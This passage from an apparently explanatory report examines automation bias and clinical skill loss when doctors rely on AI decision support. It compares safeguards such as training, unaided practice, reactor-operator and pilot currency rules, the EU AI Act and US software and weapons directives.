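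This safeguard requires a hospital to run three more models on every case. It could do harm if the models share a weakness, because a green light on a wrong recommendation would discourage checking. The trial's planted errors may also be easier for other models to catch than the mistakes an AI makes by itself. A hospital should therefore test the traffic light on real errors from its own system before relying on it.

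### Training and accountability

Warning people about a system's errors has a limited effect. In Skitka's follow-up experiment, students who learned about automation errors followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many unannounced events. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* found that even after 20 hours of AI training, physicians scored much lower with flawed advice than with correct advice.

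More specific training may work better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. For example, a radiologist who learns that the software often misses tumours behind a rib knows which part of an unmarked film to search again. A general warning that AI makes mistakes doesn't tell her where to look. However, someone has to find these weaknesses and update the training whenever the supplier changes the software.

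*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI for treating severe infections, recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice. It also recommends that clinicians assess the patient independently first, then pause to reconsider the diagnosis if the AI conflicts with their bedside findings. These proposals are consistent with research on automation bias, but the review does not test them. If clinicians pause only when the AI conflicts with their findings, the pause also can't catch mistakes that they and the AI both make.

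There is less direct evidence that accountability helps. People who know they must justify a decision may check more carefully, or may choose whichever answer is easiest to defend. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, cite a warning about a "moral crumple zone", in which clinicians and patients are blamed for failures caused by an AI whose workings they can't see.

### Practice that preserves skill

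There is no comparable set of trials on preventing skill loss. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* points out that researchers have mainly tested strategies such as answering first and displaying uncertainty as short-term interventions. A radiologist who answers first on every film probably gets more practice than one who starts from the software's label, but these experiments can't show whether she is still a better unaided reader three years later.

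The most direct approach is to schedule work without AI, but this could slow operators down and lead them to miss more disease. In the hypothetical Clinic A from the risk calculation, operators need six minutes per patient with AI and nine without, and they miss 4% of diseased patients with AI and 20% without. If they worked without AI for one patient in ten, the average time per patient would rise by 5%, from 6 to 6.3 minutes. Of the 50 diseased patients seen without AI each year, the clinic would miss about ten instead of two.

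Eight more missed diagnoses a year is a serious harm to accept for the sake of practice. The clinic could avoid many of them by showing the AI's result after the operator has answered, and the main drawback would then be the extra time. It would also have to check that the practice prevents skill loss. Doctors in the Polish and Japanese colonoscopy studies all did some of their work without AI, but unaided detection fell only in the Polish study.

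Simulators let people practise without putting patients at risk, and can include outages and rare diseases that a doctor might not see for years. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review in which simulation combined with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training. That is evidence about learning skills, not about preventing their loss, and simulated cases may not be as varied as real ones. Simulator sessions also take staff away from patients, and somebody has to prepare realistic cases with known answers.

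Practice without feedback can reinforce bad habits. If a radiologist records her own reading before seeing the software's result, the hospital can later tell her whether a biopsy confirmed her reading. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* indirectly supports giving such feedback, because AI explanations were associated with better results only when people also received feedback. But only 10 of the 74 studies it covers gave any participants feedback, and the studies measured how well people worked with AI, not how much skill they kept.

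Novices need protection because they have yet to learn the skill that experienced operators risk losing. A training programme could keep AI out of the first year, provide hints instead of answers, as in Bastani's mathematics experiment, or reveal the AI's result only after trainees have committed to their own. A complete ban could deprive trainees of something useful, since the AI-trained endoscopists in the study by Orzeszko and colleagues later did well without it. Whatever the policy, regular tests without AI would show which trainees are learning.

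### What hospitals had adopted by late 2026

According to EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern*, 88% of physicians in a survey were at least mildly apprehensive about losing skills to AI, and 70% were very or somewhat concerned about the skills of current medical students and residents. The survey measures concern, which could be high even if few doctors had lost any skill.

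In October, *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reported that some hospitals were introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Banner Health, an American hospital group, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026). The group's president of academic delivery warned that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills.

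Other organisations control which tools they introduce. A committee at Adventist HealthCare judges new AI tools by their effects on patients and clinical work, according to Chief Healthcare Executive (2025). *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026) reports that technology leaders at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and elsewhere still refuse to use AI for some purposes.

These practices are in use, but that doesn't show that they preserve skill. A committee can reject a tool that confuses doctors or gives poor advice, but at the time of purchase it can't tell whether doctors who use the tool for two years will still work well without it. Rejecting a tool prevents any skill loss it would have caused, but also denies patients its benefits.

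Strict controls can also push staff towards tools that the hospital doesn't monitor. The American Medical Association describes the rise of "shadow AI", unapproved tools that health professionals use to solve work problems faster. If a hospital removes an approved assistant to protect its doctors' skills and they switch to a public chatbot, they may get no more practice than before, and the hospital can no longer see what advice they receive.

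At a conference reported by Tanner, Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, asked which skills doctors need to retain as AI improves. He said "everybody is uncomfortable" when the AI is unavailable. That discomfort is a good reason to test whether doctors have become less capable, though it doesn't show that they have. A hospital would learn much more by comparing doctors' unaided performance with and without a safeguard than by only recording that the safeguard was adopted.

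### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

Nuclear power has some of the most specific rules on keeping skills. In the United States, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in each calendar quarter to keep active status, as Gan and Gan describe. That is 56 or 60 hours, roughly 11% of a full-time quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of the work under supervision before resuming. Each year, every licensed operator must also pass an operating test and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

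The test and the abnormal events matter because hours on shift are an imperfect measure of practice. As Bainbridge argued, an operator who spends a shift watching an automated plant gets little experience of controlling it. If the rule counted only hours, an operator could meet it while becoming steadily less able to handle a failure.

Airline pilots in the United States may serve only if they have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the preceding 90 days. This rule ensures some recent experience of two demanding parts of a flight, but it does little to show whether pilots can work out why the automation has failed, the kind of skill that suffered more among automation-reliant pilots in the simulator study by Casner and colleagues.

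In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded to an increase in manual handling errors by encouraging airlines to include manual flying in normal operations and training. A joint group from government and industry made a similar recommendation later that year. But in a 2016 audit, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots who used automation also stayed proficient in manual flight, and that it was not well placed to determine how often pilots flew manually.

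The regulator encouraged practice without measuring it, so it could not tell how much practice pilots were getting. Hospitals could avoid this problem more easily, because decision-support software can record which cases a doctor completed before seeing its result. Hospitals could count those cases to measure how much practice each doctor gets, and test doctors regularly to check whether it is enough.

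If Clinic A copied the nuclear rule and required each operator to work 56 hours a quarter without AI, each operator would see about 373 patients in that time instead of 560. The benefit is uncertain. The rule shows that a regulator considered practice worthwhile, which is weaker evidence than a trial in which some staff practised more than others.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes certain uses in areas such as employment and migration. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the system, known as automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

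The two articles address several causes of over-reliance. But the training experiments suggest that awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard. Authority to reject an output also helps little if operators don't have time to use it.

As Gan and Gan point out, the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent when AI performs the routine work, or how an organisation should check that they can manage when the AI is unavailable. A hospital could appoint an excellent radiologist to oversee its software and still have no plan for maintaining her skills. The nuclear rules are much more specific. They set out how much recent experience an operator needs, what happens after a lapse and how often to test skill.

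The Act's general wording has an advantage because the Act covers work as different as screening job applicants and reading medical images, and no single number of hours or cases would suit all of it. Regulators could keep the general duty and ask each organisation to set its own minimum for unaided performance, test staff against it and explain what it will do if they fall short. This would be more useful than a training certificate, which doesn't show what someone can do two years later.

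The Act originally scheduled these duties to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. The EU has since amended the Act, so an organisation should check the amended text for the date that applies to its system.

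### Rules for medical software and weapons

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. This condition doesn't require hospitals to check that professionals still have the skill or time to do that review. Software that analyses medical images, such as an X-ray reader, doesn't qualify for the exemption.

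US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators of weapons with autonomous functions be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for training that helps them understand what a system can and can't do, and for periodic reviews of that training. This is closer to a duty to maintain competence than the condition for medical software is, but the directive doesn't set a minimum amount of practice without the system. Because it covers weapon systems, it doesn't directly govern software that only recommends targets to people.

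Some critics doubt that any rule of this kind can make human oversight reliable. According to Kandikatla and Radeljić, the researcher Ben Green argued in 2022 that people cannot perform the oversight such policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies can therefore make faulty algorithms look legitimate without fixing them, and that institutions should take over the main responsibility for oversight. Experiments on automation bias partly support this criticism, but they also show that people catch some of a system's mistakes. A regulator could therefore require an organisation to show, by testing its own staff, how many errors its overseers catch before it may count them as a safeguard.
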